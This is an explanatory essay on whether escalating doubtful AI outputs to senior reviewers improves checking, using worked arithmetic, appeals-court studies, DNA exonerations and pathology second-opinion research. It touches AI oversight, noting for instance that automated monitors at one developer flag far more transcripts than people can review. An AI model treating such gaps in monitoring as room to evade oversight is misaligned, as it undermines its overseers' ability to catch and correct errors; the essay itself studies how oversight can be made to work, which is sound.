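# Does escalating to more senior reviewers improve the checking of AI outputs?

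## What escalation is and why it might improve checking

Escalation means passing a case from one reviewer to another who ranks higher or has the power to overrule the first. Courts, hospitals and social media platforms do this, as do many organisations that check AI outputs. A nurse, a junior engineer or an automated monitor checks the AI's output, such as a diagnosis, a code change or an answer to a customer, and sends anything that looks doubtful to someone more senior. Each level of review is a tier. The first tier sees every case, and later tiers see only the cases passed up to them. The senior reviewer is whoever sits at the higher tier, whether that rank comes from years of service, office, training or practice. Layered oversight is the general term for checking an AI system through several tiers of human or AI reviewers.

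Escalation is appealing because a second review by a better judge should remove mistakes that the first reviewer left in. But the higher-tier reviewer's decision overrides the first one even when it is wrong.

### Common forms

Escalation takes several forms, which differ in what triggers them and whether the later verdict is binding. In a second opinion, another practitioner reviews the same case, usually at the request of the patient or the first clinician, and gives advice. This counts as escalation only if the second practitioner ranks higher or can overrule the first. Arbitration settles a case that two earlier readers disagree on or that one of them has flagged. In an appeal, the losing party asks a higher body, typically a court, to review the decision. That body can uphold or overturn it, and often checks only for certain kinds of error instead of deciding the whole case again.

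Under a sign-off rule, a senior person must approve every case of a certain kind, even if nobody has raised a doubt or dispute. Amazon reportedly planned such a rule for AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers, though the company denies having one (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Sign-offs that look identical on paper can differ greatly in value. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), separates ceremonial sign-off from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning.

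The last form is the escalation queue, in which the first tier flags cases and reviewers at the next tier work through as many as they can. Doubt is only one possible reason for a flag. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), a design in which tiers of AI agents check one another's work on healthcare questions, a case can be escalated because of its assessed risk, the agents' confidence or their failure to agree, and it may go to human clinicians. Requests for a human often came with higher confidence among the agents. The queue for human reviewers can also be very long. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

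### Ability and authority

Evaluative ability is how well a reviewer tells correct outputs from faulty ones. Authority is the power to make a verdict final, whether or not it is right. Organisations try to promote people who judge well, so the two often go together and are easy to confuse.

A senior reviewer's verdict can be binding and still be wrong, as a quarterfinal of the 2004 US Open shows. In tennis, line judges report to the chair umpire, as NBC Olympics explains in its guide to the officials. Serena Williams hit a backhand that landed an inch or so inside the line, and the line judge called it correctly. The chair umpire, Mariana Alves, overruled the call from the opposite side of the court and gave the point to Jennifer Capriati. Television replays showed the ball in, as CBS News reported in *Controversy Mars Key Open Match* (2004), and the tournament referee conceded the error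 in a statement that the Los Angeles Times printed in *As the Lines Get Blurred, Capriati Upsets Serena*. Capriati kept the point and won the match. The overrule was wrong because the line judge, who had less authority, had the better view. This one case is not evidence that umpires generally judge worse than line judges.

The replay exposed the error because it was independent of both officials. It supplied ground truth, which is a correct answer established by something other than the reviewer being assessed. The US Open introduced Hawk-Eye instant replay two years later, according to its organiser, the USTA. People who check AI outputs often have no such device. In its experiment, *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, counted an output as correct if it agreed with labels from human coders, which are also judgements and may sometimes be wrong. The worst arrangement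 is to treat the senior reviewer's verdict as the correct answer, because the senior reviewer then scores 100% by definition and nobody can find out whether rank is associated with skill.

Research on oversight also distinguishes ability from authority. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person overseeing an AI system needs causal power (the means to change what the system does or what follows from it) and epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise an imminent risk and the action that would avert it). It adds self-control and fitting intentions, since a distracted or unwilling overseer would also be ineffective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the control to carry it out. Its framework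 spreads oversight over hierarchical layers. For example, an operator might monitor single outputs while a domain expert handles the borderline cases.

Legal texts also list competence and authority separately. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to embedded ones, according to the Council of the European Union's *Timeline*. In Britain, the law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the data protection regulator's draft guidance as calling for a human decision-maker who has real authority, understands the basis of the automated output and can challenge or override it. Authority is easier to supply than competence, because an organisation can write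 it into a job description. Article 26 gives no measure of competence. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the research literature also tends to invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. First-tier reviewers check every answer. They flag 70 of the wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones.

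Sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs (in medicine, diseased patients) that a reviewer flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. Specificity is the share of sound outputs (in medicine, healthy patients) that a reviewer lets pass, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. To calculate either figure, someone has to know which 100 answers were wrong (the ground truth).

If the organisation withheld all 160 flagged answers, it would make 120 mistakes, releasing 30 wrong answers and withholding 90 right ones. Suppose it instead escalates the 160 to a senior reviewer whose sensitivity and specificity on these cases are both 90%. This reviewer upholds 63 of the 70 true flags and 9 of the 90 false ones. The mistakes fall to 46, which are the 30 wrong answers that were never escalated, 7 wrong answers that the senior reviewer released, and 9 right answers withheld.

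The table sets this skilled senior beside some less useful ones. "Mistakes" adds the wrong answers released to the right answers withheld.

| Who decides on the 160 flags | Wrong answers caught | Right answers withheld | Mistakes | Flags overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senior who approves every flag (same result as no senior) | 70 | 90 | 120 | 0% |
| A skilled senior (90% and 90%) | 63 | 9 | 46 | 55% |
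| A senior who tosses a coin | 35 | 45 | 110 | 50% |
| A senior who dismisses every flag | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Adding the skilled senior sharply reduces total mistakes, but the organisation now catches 63 wrong answers instead of 70. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases cannot find errors the first tier missed, and may wrongly dismiss some that it caught. The whole reduction in mistakes comes from clearing false alarms.

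Whether the senior reduces harm overall depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If releasing a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as withholding a right one, the total harm is 30*k* + 90 without the senior and 37*k* + 9 with the senior. The senior therefore reduces harm when *k* is below about 11.6. For a shop's customer-service assistant, *k* is probably well below that. For a system that looks for bleeding on brain scans, *k* may be higher, in which case even this quite skilled senior would increase the harm by wrongly sending 7 more patients home.

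The coin toss leaves 110 mistakes, fewer than the approving senior's 120, even though it involves no skill. This happens because 90 of the 160 flags are false, so discarding flags at random removes more mistakes than it adds. Discarding every flag leaves only 100 mistakes, the same number as not checking at all. A drop in total mistakes is therefore weak evidence of skill when most flags are false. A better measure is the share of remaining flags that are true. That share is 44% for the original 160 flags, still 44% (35 of 80) after the coin toss, and 88% (63 of 72) after the skilled senior's review.

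The last column of the table is the reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that a higher tier overturns. Organisations can record it without any ground truth, but it is a poor measure of what the senior tier contributes. The skilled senior overturns 88 flags, 81 of them rightly, while the coin overturns 80, only 45 of them rightly. Yet their reversal rates are nearly the same, at 55% and 50%.

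### The argument in five premises

The claim that escalation makes checking more accurate rests on five premises.

1. Selection: the faulty cases reach the senior reviewer.
2. Skill: that reviewer is more skilled at such cases than the first tier.
3. Time and information: the reviewer has enough of both to put the skill to use.
4. Independence: the reviewer judges the case afresh.
5. Authority: the verdict takes effect.

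Senior reviewers can correct only the errors that reach them. In the example, 30 wrong answers never leave the first tier, so they would remain even if the senior reviewer made no errors. *Beyond accuracy* makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not only on how competent the reviewers are, although the study did not test how well reviewers perform.

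The premise about skill covers only "such cases", meaning those the first tier found suspicious. A reviewer who is excellent at routine work may do much worse on them. The 90% figures in the example describe the senior's performance on the 160 flagged answers, and a figure from ordinary work might not apply to them.

Reviewers need information as well as skill. According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, substantive review requires the evidence behind an output, some indication of how uncertain it is, the sources the system retrieved, and clear criteria. They found repeated warnings in the literature that reviewers start approving outputs as a formality when they have too many cases or when the output reads fluently enough. They also note that most independent evaluations of oversight took place under simulated conditions.

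A senior reviewer's independence can fail in at least three ways. The reviewer may defer to the first tier, in the extreme case by approving every flag. The reviewer may instead defer to the AI because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. Even a reviewer who defers to neither may make correlated errors, which are mistakes on the same cases as the first tier, perhaps because both had the same training.

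Even a senior reviewer who is no more skilled than the first tier, with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, can reduce mistakes if their errors are unrelated to the first tier's. In that case, 49 true flags and 9 false ones survive, and total mistakes fall from 120 to 60, although 21 true flags are lost. If the same reviewer repeats every first-tier error, all 160 flags survive and the total stays at 120, so escalation doesn't help when the senior has neither extra skill nor independence.

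Authority differs from the other four because it does not affect whether a verdict is right. It determines how many of a senior reviewer's reversals the organisation carries out. The skilled senior makes 81 right reversals and 7 wrong ones, so acting on all of them removes a net 74 mistakes. Acting on half, chosen without regard to their quality, removes 37, and ignoring them all removes none. Some authority is therefore necessary to realise a gain, but selection, skill, time and independence produce it. If a senior makes more wrong reversals than right ones, greater authority adds more mistakes.

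Escalation becomes more likely to add mistakes as the first tier improves. Suppose the first-tier reviewers had flagged the same 70 wrong answers but only 10 right ones, leaving 40 mistakes. A coin-tossing senior with full authority would then reverse 5 flags correctly and 35 incorrectly, raising the number of mistakes to 70. Even the skilled senior would barely help, reversing 9 flags correctly and 7 incorrectly and leaving 38 mistakes.

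## Reversal and correction: what appeals courts show

Courts have used escalation for centuries and publish many of their decisions, so studying appeals is a good way to test whether a higher tier corrects mistakes. But a reversal shows only that two courts disagree, and either may be wrong.

US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion in *Brown v. Allen* (1953) that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses some of the decisions, because judges on different courts tend to differ in outlook. A reversal, he argued, is therefore "not proof that justice is thereby better done". He described the justices as "infallible only because we are final" and had no doubt that if there were a court above theirs, it would reverse many of their own reversals of state courts.

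Jackson was arguing against an extra tier of review. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts could thoroughly review state criminal proceedings even when it had declined to hear an earlier appeal. Jackson objected that this gave prisoners virtually a new trial. The higher court he imagined did not exist, so nobody could check his prediction, but simple arithmetic supports it.

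### Why a reversal rate is ambiguous

Suppose a trial court decides 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and gets 70 right. An appeals court reconsiders all 100 and is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the trial court's. It reverses 27 of the 30 wrong decisions and 7 of the 70 right ones, 34 in all. A third court with the same accuracy would overturn about 9 of those 34 reversals, and about 3 of the 9 would be new mistakes.

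If the two courts' abilities are swapped, the trial court gets 90 of the 100 cases right and the appeals court is right only 70% of the time. The appeals court then reverses 7 of the 10 wrong decisions and 27 of the 90 right ones, again 34 reversals in total. Both appeals courts reverse 34% of decisions, but the more accurate one raises the number of right outcomes from 70 to 90, while the less accurate one lowers it from 90 to 70. In general, if the lower court is right with probability *p* and the higher court with probability *q*, the reversal rate is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which stays the same when *p* and *q* are swapped.

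Treating the appeals court's verdicts as correct gives the trial court a score of 66% in both situations, however many cases are collected. Finding out which court is better requires ground truth. The rates at which social media platforms overturn their own moderators' decisions are ambiguous in the same way.

### Do patent judges learn from being reversed?

Research on American patent cases shows how hard it is to interpret reversals without ground truth. In *Practice Makes Perfect?*, Schwartz (2008) asked whether trial judges learn from having a higher court review their work. He studied claim construction, in which a judge decides what the words defining a patented invention mean, often settling the case. Appeals go to a single court, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which in the period he studied decided the meaning without deferring to the trial judge.

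Schwartz collected 952 appeals from April 1996 to June 2007, involving 453 district judges and a few magistrate judges. The Federal Circuit disagreed with the reading of at least one term in 38% of the appeals, and overturned or sent back about 30% for that reason. If judges learned from review, those with more past appeals should have had fewer reversals, but Schwartz found no such trend among district judges.

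| Judge's earlier appeals on claim construction | Cases | Overturned or sent back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 453 | 29.6% |
| 1 | 197 | 27.4% |
| 2 | 106 | 30.2% |
| 3 | 56 | 28.6% |
| 4 | 30 | 50.0% |
| 5 or more | 72 | 27.8% |

The 50% figure rests on only 30 cases, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Handling more patent lawsuits did not help either. Judges with more than 150 of them had 27% of their appealed cases overturned or sent back, against 26% for judges with ten or fewer. Reversals seemed to fall over judges' first 20 years or so on the bench and then rise, but that pattern could also be chance.

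Other measures of expertise gave similar results. Schwartz's follow-up, *Courting specialization*, found no evidence that judges at the US International Trade Commission, whom many regard as patent experts, construed claims more accurately than ordinary district courts. Mike Schuster found that judges with science or engineering degrees did no better than the rest, but he had only 19 decisions by 8 such judges, as the patent law blog Written Description (2011) pointed out.

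Schwartz considers several explanations, which have different implications for escalation. Trial judges may be unable or unwilling to learn such technical work. In that case the higher court may well be correcting real mistakes, and the remedy would be better judges in the first tier. Alternatively, the Federal Circuit may explain its decisions badly, so that a reversal fixes one case without helping trial judges decide later ones. Or patent claims may have several defensible readings. A reversal would then replace one reasonable answer with another, making the outcome final but no more accurate.

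Schwartz also acknowledges that his method assumes the Federal Circuit is right. If it is often wrong, trial judges could improve without much change in their reversal rates. In the arithmetic above, a trial court that improves from 70% to 90% accuracy cuts its reversal rate from 34% to 18% when the appeals court is right 90% of the time. When the appeals court is right 70% of the time, the rate falls only from 42% to 34%, and when it decides at random, the rate stays at 50%. Schwartz cites research by R. Polk Wagner and Lee Petherbridge that gives some reason to doubt the Federal Circuit's consistency. They found that the outcome depended on which of its judges heard the appeal, though Schwartz notes that scholars still dispute this.

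Reversal rates also depend on which cases are appealed. Most patent suits settle, and the losing side decides whether to appeal. If litigants appeal against a respected judge only when the case is close, that judge's reversal rate will make them look less skilled than they are. Schwartz found signs of a slight bias in which cases reached appeal. We therefore cannot tell from his data whether the trial judges failed to learn or the Federal Circuit was a poor standard for judging them.

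### Convictions that DNA later disproved

DNA has supplied the missing ground truth in some criminal cases. Garrett (2008), in *Judging Innocence*, studied the first 200 people whom DNA tests cleared after American courts had convicted them. They were exonerated between 1989 and April 2007. Nearly all of the convictions were for rape, murder or both. Mistaken eyewitnesses had helped to convict 79% of them, and 16% had falsely confessed.

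In 133 of the 200 cases, courts gave written reasons for their decisions on appeal or in later challenges. Garrett counted a reversal only if a court ordered a new trial and the order survived any further appeal. By that measure, 18 of the 133 defendants (14%) won a reversal before DNA testing exonerated them.

Going up through more tiers helped only a few. All 133 brought a direct appeal, and 13 won a reversal. Sixty went on to further proceedings in state courts, where one more won a reversal. Thirty sought federal habeas corpus, the kind of review at issue in *Brown v. Allen*, and four won a reversal. Thirty-one asked the Supreme Court to hear their cases. The Court heard only Larry Youngblood's and ruled against him, twelve years before DNA exonerated him.

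Higher courts sometimes undid correct rulings. Courts threw out the convictions of 25 of these innocent people at some point, but in seven cases a higher court overturned the order for a new trial. Of the 18 people whose reversals stood, 12 were retried, and new juries convicted all of them. The other six were awaiting retrial when DNA cleared them.

A 14% reversal rate is still far above the 1% to 2% that Garrett gives for criminal review in general, which could mean that the judges sensed some of these people were innocent. To test this, he built a comparison group. He excluded the 12 death penalty cases because courts reverse those unusually often. He then matched each of the remaining 121 with a randomly chosen case from the same state, with a conviction for the same crime and a decision reported in the same year, in which no DNA test had shown guilt or innocence.

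| | People later proved innocent | Matched cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capital convictions reversed | 11 of 121 (9%) | 12 of 121 (10%) |
| Of those, reversed over unreliable evidence | 7 of 11 | 6 of 12 |
| A court ruled that an error at trial was harmless | 32% | 26% |
| A court called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming" | 10% | 8% |

(In the last two rows, the figures for the innocent include the 12 death penalty cases.)

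Appeals courts reversed 9% of the convictions of people later cleared by DNA, matching the rate for a comparison group convicted of similar crimes. Courts were also about as likely to call the evidence against the innocent "overwhelming" as in the comparison group's cases. Without the DNA results, the reversal rate would have looked normal.

Garrett describes the difference of one reversal as statistically insignificant, but the groups are small. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a reversal rate 8 percentage points lower for the innocent to one 7 points higher. Appeals courts may therefore have had a modest ability to pick out innocent people that would not show up in a sample of this size.

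### How far Garrett's result reaches

Garrett's study cannot show what share of all innocent prisoners appeals courts free. Prisoners freed by an ordinary appeal seldom need a DNA test, so few of them would appear in his sample. If appeals permanently freed 40 of every 100 innocent prisoners, those 40 would be missing, and the reversal rate would cover only cases from the other 60. Garrett calls his work a study of known failures.

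The same gap distorts the comparison. Garrett drew the matched cases from reported decisions whatever happened afterwards, so they could include people who won a reversal and went free for good. Most innocent people who did the same were missing from the innocent group. The two groups could therefore show similar rates even if innocent people actually win more often. This seriously weakens the inference that judges could not tell the innocent from the guilty, by an amount that cannot be measured from the data.

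Some people in the comparison group may have been innocent, but this matters less, because they could hide a strong effect only if they made up a very large share of the group. If a share *s* of the group is innocent, the observed difference in reversal rates is 1 − *s* times the true difference between innocent and guilty people. Garrett cites an estimate that 3.3% to 5% of death sentences for rape and murder in the 1980s were wrongful. If 5% of his comparison group were innocent, the observed difference would still be 95% of the true one.

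On the other hand, the comparison group had more rapes by acquaintances, in which the dispute is usually about consent rather than the attacker's identity. Because of this difference, Garrett would have expected the innocent group to win more reversals than it did.

The innocent prisoners also pursued their cases further. Among those not sentenced to death, 17% filed for federal habeas corpus, compared with 9% of the comparison group. This fits the economist Steven Shavell's theory that people are more likely to appeal when a court has wronged them. However, persistent prisoners are probably also more likely to obtain a DNA test.

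Another defence of the judges is that legal rules limit what they can review. Appeals courts mostly look for legal errors in a fixed record of the trial and leave it to the jury to decide which witnesses to believe. Jackson approved of this, and complained in *Brown v. Allen* that prisoners almost always wanted the Supreme Court to weigh the facts differently, which he thought it should rarely do. In Garrett's sample, 60 people argued that the evidence was too weak to convict them, and one won. Such a claim fails if any rational juror could have found guilt. Another 29 challenged how the police had obtained an eyewitness identification, and 16 relied on state rules about new evidence of innocence, but none of these claims succeeded. Many of the prisoners had no new evidence until someone tested the DNA.

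The low reversal rate may therefore reflect missing information and a narrow task more than poor judgement. It counts most clearly against the premise about time and information, one of the five in the case for escalation. A senior reviewer checking an AI system's diagnosis could be in a similar position. If the file contains only the AI's summary and the first reviewer's note, the senior reviewer can notice a skipped step but may be unable to detect a false test result.

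However, better information did not always lead to a correction. Courts refused relief to at least 12 of the 200 people after initial DNA results had excluded them. In Larry Holdren's case, a federal appeals court knew that a DNA test contradicted the hair evidence from his trial but ruled the discrepancy harmless. Forty-one people needed a pardon, often because no court could or would release them.

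### Random quality review of veterans' appeals

Garrett could match his cases only on a few features. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, cases were selected at random for extra review, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in other respects. The Board hears veterans' appeals of decisions about their benefits. A veteran who loses there can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which often remands the case, or sends it back for further work or a new decision.

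*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases from 2003 to 2016. A team of full-time staff attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of the judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft. One stated goal was to reduce remands, but the reviews had no appreciable effect on either remands or appeals. A small sample might explain Garrett's result, but it does not explain this one, because Ho and colleagues describe their estimates as precise.

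Throughout this time, the Board told Congress and the public that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, the court still remanded nearly three-quarters of them.

A high remand rate can be consistent with a high accuracy rate, because veterans appeal only some decisions. Suppose that 94 of 100 decisions were sound and that veterans appealed 8, including all 6 faulty ones. The court would be right to remand three-quarters of the appeals. But selective appeals can't explain remands of decisions that the reviewers had specifically passed as error-free. If the court was right about those, the reviewers either missed the errors or applied a laxer standard.

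Ho and colleagues blame the standard, and conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The quality reviews also produced the Board's accuracy figure, so every error the attorneys recorded made the Board look worse. The Board counted errors very leniently. In the companion article *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues write that the programme "failed on its own terms" and that the Board used it to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. Ames had run the quality review office, so he knew the programme from the inside. He also had a stake in the argument, because the article's proposed reforms draw on a pilot he designed.

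The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that many of the problems remained. Curda (2023) presented its findings to a House subcommittee in *VA Disability Benefits*. The reviewing attorneys looked only for errors that the Board considered "undebatable". A majority of the team and its chief had to agree before a judge received any feedback, and the judge could then ignore it. The Board did not monitor whether judges corrected the errors. It had also lost data, so the GAO could not verify the accuracy rate for two of the four years it examined. Over the latest three years, the court remanded about 80% of the appealed decisions, often because the Board had not explained its findings adequately.

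The experiment tested a weak form of review, because the attorneys could advise judges but not overrule them. By a strict definition, this was not escalation. Reviewers with more authority and a broader task might have done better. Remands are also an imperfect measure, since a badly explained decision may still be correct. Some remands come from an agreement between the veteran's representative and the department's lawyers, before any judge has ruled. But reducing remands was one of the programme's goals, so it is fair to judge the programme by them.

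The conflict of interest that Ho and colleagues describe could easily arise in checking AI outputs. If a company advertises the share of its AI's answers that senior reviewers approve, it has a reason to prefer reviewers who find few faults.

### What appeals do well

Even Jackson accepted, in his U.S. Supreme Court opinion, that federal law can be uniform only if a central authority has the last word. When trial judges read the same rule differently, people in the same position are treated differently. A higher court can end this by choosing one reading, even if the other was equally sensible. Similarly, two people checking a chatbot's answers may disagree about whether it should give medicine doses. A senior reviewer can make their decisions consistent by settling the question, which requires authority more than better judgement.

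But the ruling has to be clear. In 2005 the full Federal Circuit tried to clarify how judges should read patent claims. The share of cases it overturned or sent back over claim construction fell from 41.6% in 2004 to 19.4% in 2006. Schwartz thought it was too early to tell whether the ruling was responsible, and Wagner and Petherbridge could not confirm that it had made the court's decisions more predictable. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, nobody was checking whether different judges decided similar cases alike. Curda reported that the GAO recommended the Board study this and that the Board disagreed.

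Appeals courts are also well placed to correct procedural errors, because the trial record often contains everything they need. They can check whether the judge gave the jury a particular instruction or excluded a piece of evidence without deciding which witness told the truth. Such rulings can also improve later trials. When the New Jersey Supreme Court reversed McKinley Cromedy's rape conviction, it announced a new rule that juries should hear about the risk of mistakes when witnesses identify someone of another race. DNA later showed that the witness in his case had made such a mistake.

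A retrial that corrects a procedural error can still end in the wrong verdict. A Maryland court overturned Kirk Bloodsworth's conviction for rape and murder because the state had concealed police reports that pointed to another suspect. Garrett records that a second jury also convicted him, although he was innocent.

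## Skill: whether senior reviewers are more accurate

The skill premise is that senior reviewers judge doubtful cases better than first-tier reviewers do. "Senior" can mean at least four things: long service, high rank, specialist training, or current practice on the same kind of case. One person may have all four, but often doesn't. For example, a head of engineering who stopped reviewing code five years ago has high rank and long service but little current practice. Research outside AI suggests that specialist training and current practice are much more reliably associated with better judgement than long service or high rank are.

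### Second opinions on breast biopsies

Pathologists examine breast biopsies under a microscope to decide whether the tissue is cancerous. In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) estimated how much second opinions would improve these diagnoses. They recruited 115 pathologists from eight US states and gave each one 60 biopsies from a pool of 240, with one slide per biopsy. The pathologists sorted the biopsies into four categories of increasing seriousness: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. Three experienced breast pathologists had examined all 240 biopsies separately and then agreed on a reference diagnosis for each, which counted as the right answer.

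Elmore and colleagues simulated second opinions by combining diagnoses that the 115 pathologists had made independently. If the first two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis was final. If they disagreed, a third pathologist's diagnosis was added, and the final diagnosis was the category that two of the three had chosen or, if all three differed, the middle one. The researchers ran this procedure on every possible ordered trio of pathologists who had read the same biopsy, over 5.1 million combinations. They compared 12 strategies that differed in which cases got a second opinion and who gave it.

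Single pathologists misclassified 24.7% of the biopsies. When every case got a second opinion, the error rate fell to 18.1%. Under eight strategies in which only some cases got a second opinion, error rates ranged from 19.2% to 23.9%. The rate was lowest when cases got a second opinion if the first pathologist wanted one or laboratory policy required it. It was highest when only diagnoses of invasive cancer got one, and that improvement over a single pathologist was so small that it could be due to chance. Many American laboratories require a second review of invasive cancer diagnoses, although single pathologists misclassified only 3.9% of the invasive cancers in the study.

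The last three strategies took account of how many breast biopsies pathologists currently read. Forty of the pathologists read at least ten a week, which the researchers called high volume. Working alone, they were wrong on 21.5% of cases, compared with 26.4% for low-volume pathologists. When high-volume pathologists gave every opinion, the error rate was 14.3% (95% confidence interval 10.9% to 18.0%), the lowest of any strategy. The largest improvement over a single reader came when a low-volume pathologist read first and high-volume pathologists gave the second and, if needed, third opinions.

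Single pathologists misclassified 52.2% of atypia cases, and the error rate stayed above 34% under every strategy. The first two readers disagreed on 56% of atypia cases but on only 4% of invasive cancers.

These error rates are higher than patients would face in practice, because the researchers deliberately included many hard cases and pathologists can normally look at more than one slide. So the comparisons between strategies are more informative than the rates themselves.

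### Adding a reader and adding a better reader

Part of this improvement was unrelated to seniority. The error rate fell by 6.6 percentage points when all 240 biopsies got a second opinion, even though the second and third readers came from the same 115 people as the first and so were no more skilled on average.

The rule for settling disagreements explains why, because its result is always the middle one of the three diagnoses. Suppose a share *x* of pathologists would rate a particular biopsy as less serious than it is. A randomly chosen trio makes that mistake only if at least two of its members do, which has probability *x*²(3 − 2*x*). Trios therefore make the mistake less often than single pathologists when *x* is below half, and more often when it is above half. If 10% of pathologists would make the mistake, about 3% of trios would. At 30%, the figure for trios is 22%, and at 70% it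 is 78%.

High-volume pathologists did improve accuracy beyond this. Replacing one low-volume reader with one high-volume reader cut the error rate by 4.9 points, from 26.4% to 21.5%. Adding more high-volume readers cut it by another 7.2 points, to 14.3%. By this calculation, adding readers reduced errors more than choosing a better reader did.

A high-volume pathologist who overruled everyone else would be wrong 21.5% of the time, compared with 18.1% for trios drawn from all the pathologists, most of whom were low-volume. If the senior reviewer is only somewhat better than the first tier, an organisation may therefore do better to ask a third person to settle disagreements than to give the senior reviewer the final decision.

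### Specialist training and skin lesions

The same research group found a different balance for moles and melanomas. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) used the same method with 187 pathologists, each of whom examined 48 skin samples from a pool of 240. The pathologists sorted the samples into five classes, from harmless moles to thicker invasive melanomas. Seventy-four were dermatopathologists, who had a fellowship or board certification in skin pathology, and the other 113 were general pathologists. The right answer was again the consensus of three experienced pathologists.

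| Who gave the opinions | Samples misclassified |
|---|---|
| One general pathologist | 52.8% |
| General pathologists for all opinions | 50.1% |
| General pathologists first and second, dermatopathologist third | 46.0% |
| General pathologist first, dermatopathologists second and third | 40.7% |
| One dermatopathologist | 40.5% |
| Dermatopathologists for all opinions | 36.7% |

(Each group called on a third reader only if the first two disagreed.)

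Replacing a general pathologist with a dermatopathologist cut the error rate by 12.3 points, while adding more general pathologists cut it by only 2.7 points. A general pathologist backed by two dermatopathologists did no better than one dermatopathologist alone, so in this case a dermatopathologist could simply have overruled the general pathologist.

The extra general pathologists helped so little because they tended to make the same mistake of rating a lesion as less serious than the reference panel did. A single general pathologist did this with 46.7% of the samples, and groups did it with 47.1%. As the arithmetic predicts, groups reduced only the rarer mistake, rating a lesion as more serious than the panel did with 2.9% of samples, against 6.1% for a single pathologist.

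Even when dermatopathologists gave all the opinions, they misclassified 65% of the moderately abnormal moles, the hardest cases. Piepkorn and colleagues describe the improvements from second opinions as modest and suggest that pathology needs better diagnostic technology and simpler categories.

One strategy called for a second opinion only when the first reader diagnosed thicker melanoma. Pathologists then missed 33.6% of the thicker melanomas, up from 27.9% with no second opinion. The later readers could overturn a correct diagnosis but never saw the melanomas that the first reader had missed.

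The dermatopathologists generally had fewer years of experience than the general pathologists. Only 12% of them had interpreted such lesions for 20 years or more, compared with 42% of the general pathologists, and they were about seven years younger on average. A laboratory that ranked its staff by length of service would often have sent difficult samples from the more accurate group to the less accurate one.

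The training may not have caused this difference. Skin lesions made up at least a tenth of the caseload for 95% of the dermatopathologists but only 34% of the general pathologists, so the trained group was also getting more practice. Doctors who choose to specialise in skin may also have had more aptitude for it to begin with.

In both studies, the right answer was an expert opinion. Elmore and colleagues considered using patients' later outcomes instead, but treatment changes the course of the disease. The reliance on expert opinion matters most for the comparison between specialists and generalists. Piepkorn and colleagues point out that the features of these lesions vary continuously, so each pathologist has to decide where to draw the lines between diagnoses. Dermatopathologists may match the panel partly because their training taught them to draw those lines in the same places. Some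 of the 12-point gap could therefore reflect a shared convention rather than a better ability to tell which patients are in danger.

Data from routine diagnosis also fit the idea that practice improves accuracy, but they are harder to interpret. Ronchi, Pagliuca and colleagues (2021), in *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, reviewed 121 skin lesions that other centres had diagnosed before the patients came to a specialist unit in Naples. The unit's experts changed the basic diagnostic category of 27 of the 95 lesions from centres that diagnosed fewer than 100 melanomas a year, but only 3 of the 26 from busier centres. The researchers treated the second opinion as correct, so these figures are reversal rates and have the weakness that the appeals courts illustrate. The Naples experts also cut fresh slides and ordered extra tests, so they had better information as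 well as more practice.

### Years of service

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected studies that related doctors' age or years in practice to their knowledge or the quality of their care, and found 62 evaluations in 59 articles.

| Result as years in practice increased | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Worse on every outcome | 32 (52%) |
| Worse on some outcomes, no difference on others | 13 (21%) |
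| No difference | 13 (21%) |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 (3%) |
| Better on some outcomes, no difference on others | 1 (2%) |
| Better on every outcome | 1 (2%) |

All 12 evaluations of medical knowledge found that it declined with years in practice. The strongest study of patient outcomes covered 39,007 patients hospitalized with heart attacks and the 4,546 doctors who treated them. Mortality was 0.5% higher for each year since the doctor had left medical school, after adjusting for specialty and caseload, although the estimate was imprecise.

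Choudhry and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that doctors learn their methods in training and do not update them regularly. Another possibility is a difference between generations. Doctors who trained before medicine adopted evidence-based guidelines may score badly on tests of whether they follow those guidelines, and today's young doctors may not decline in the same way.

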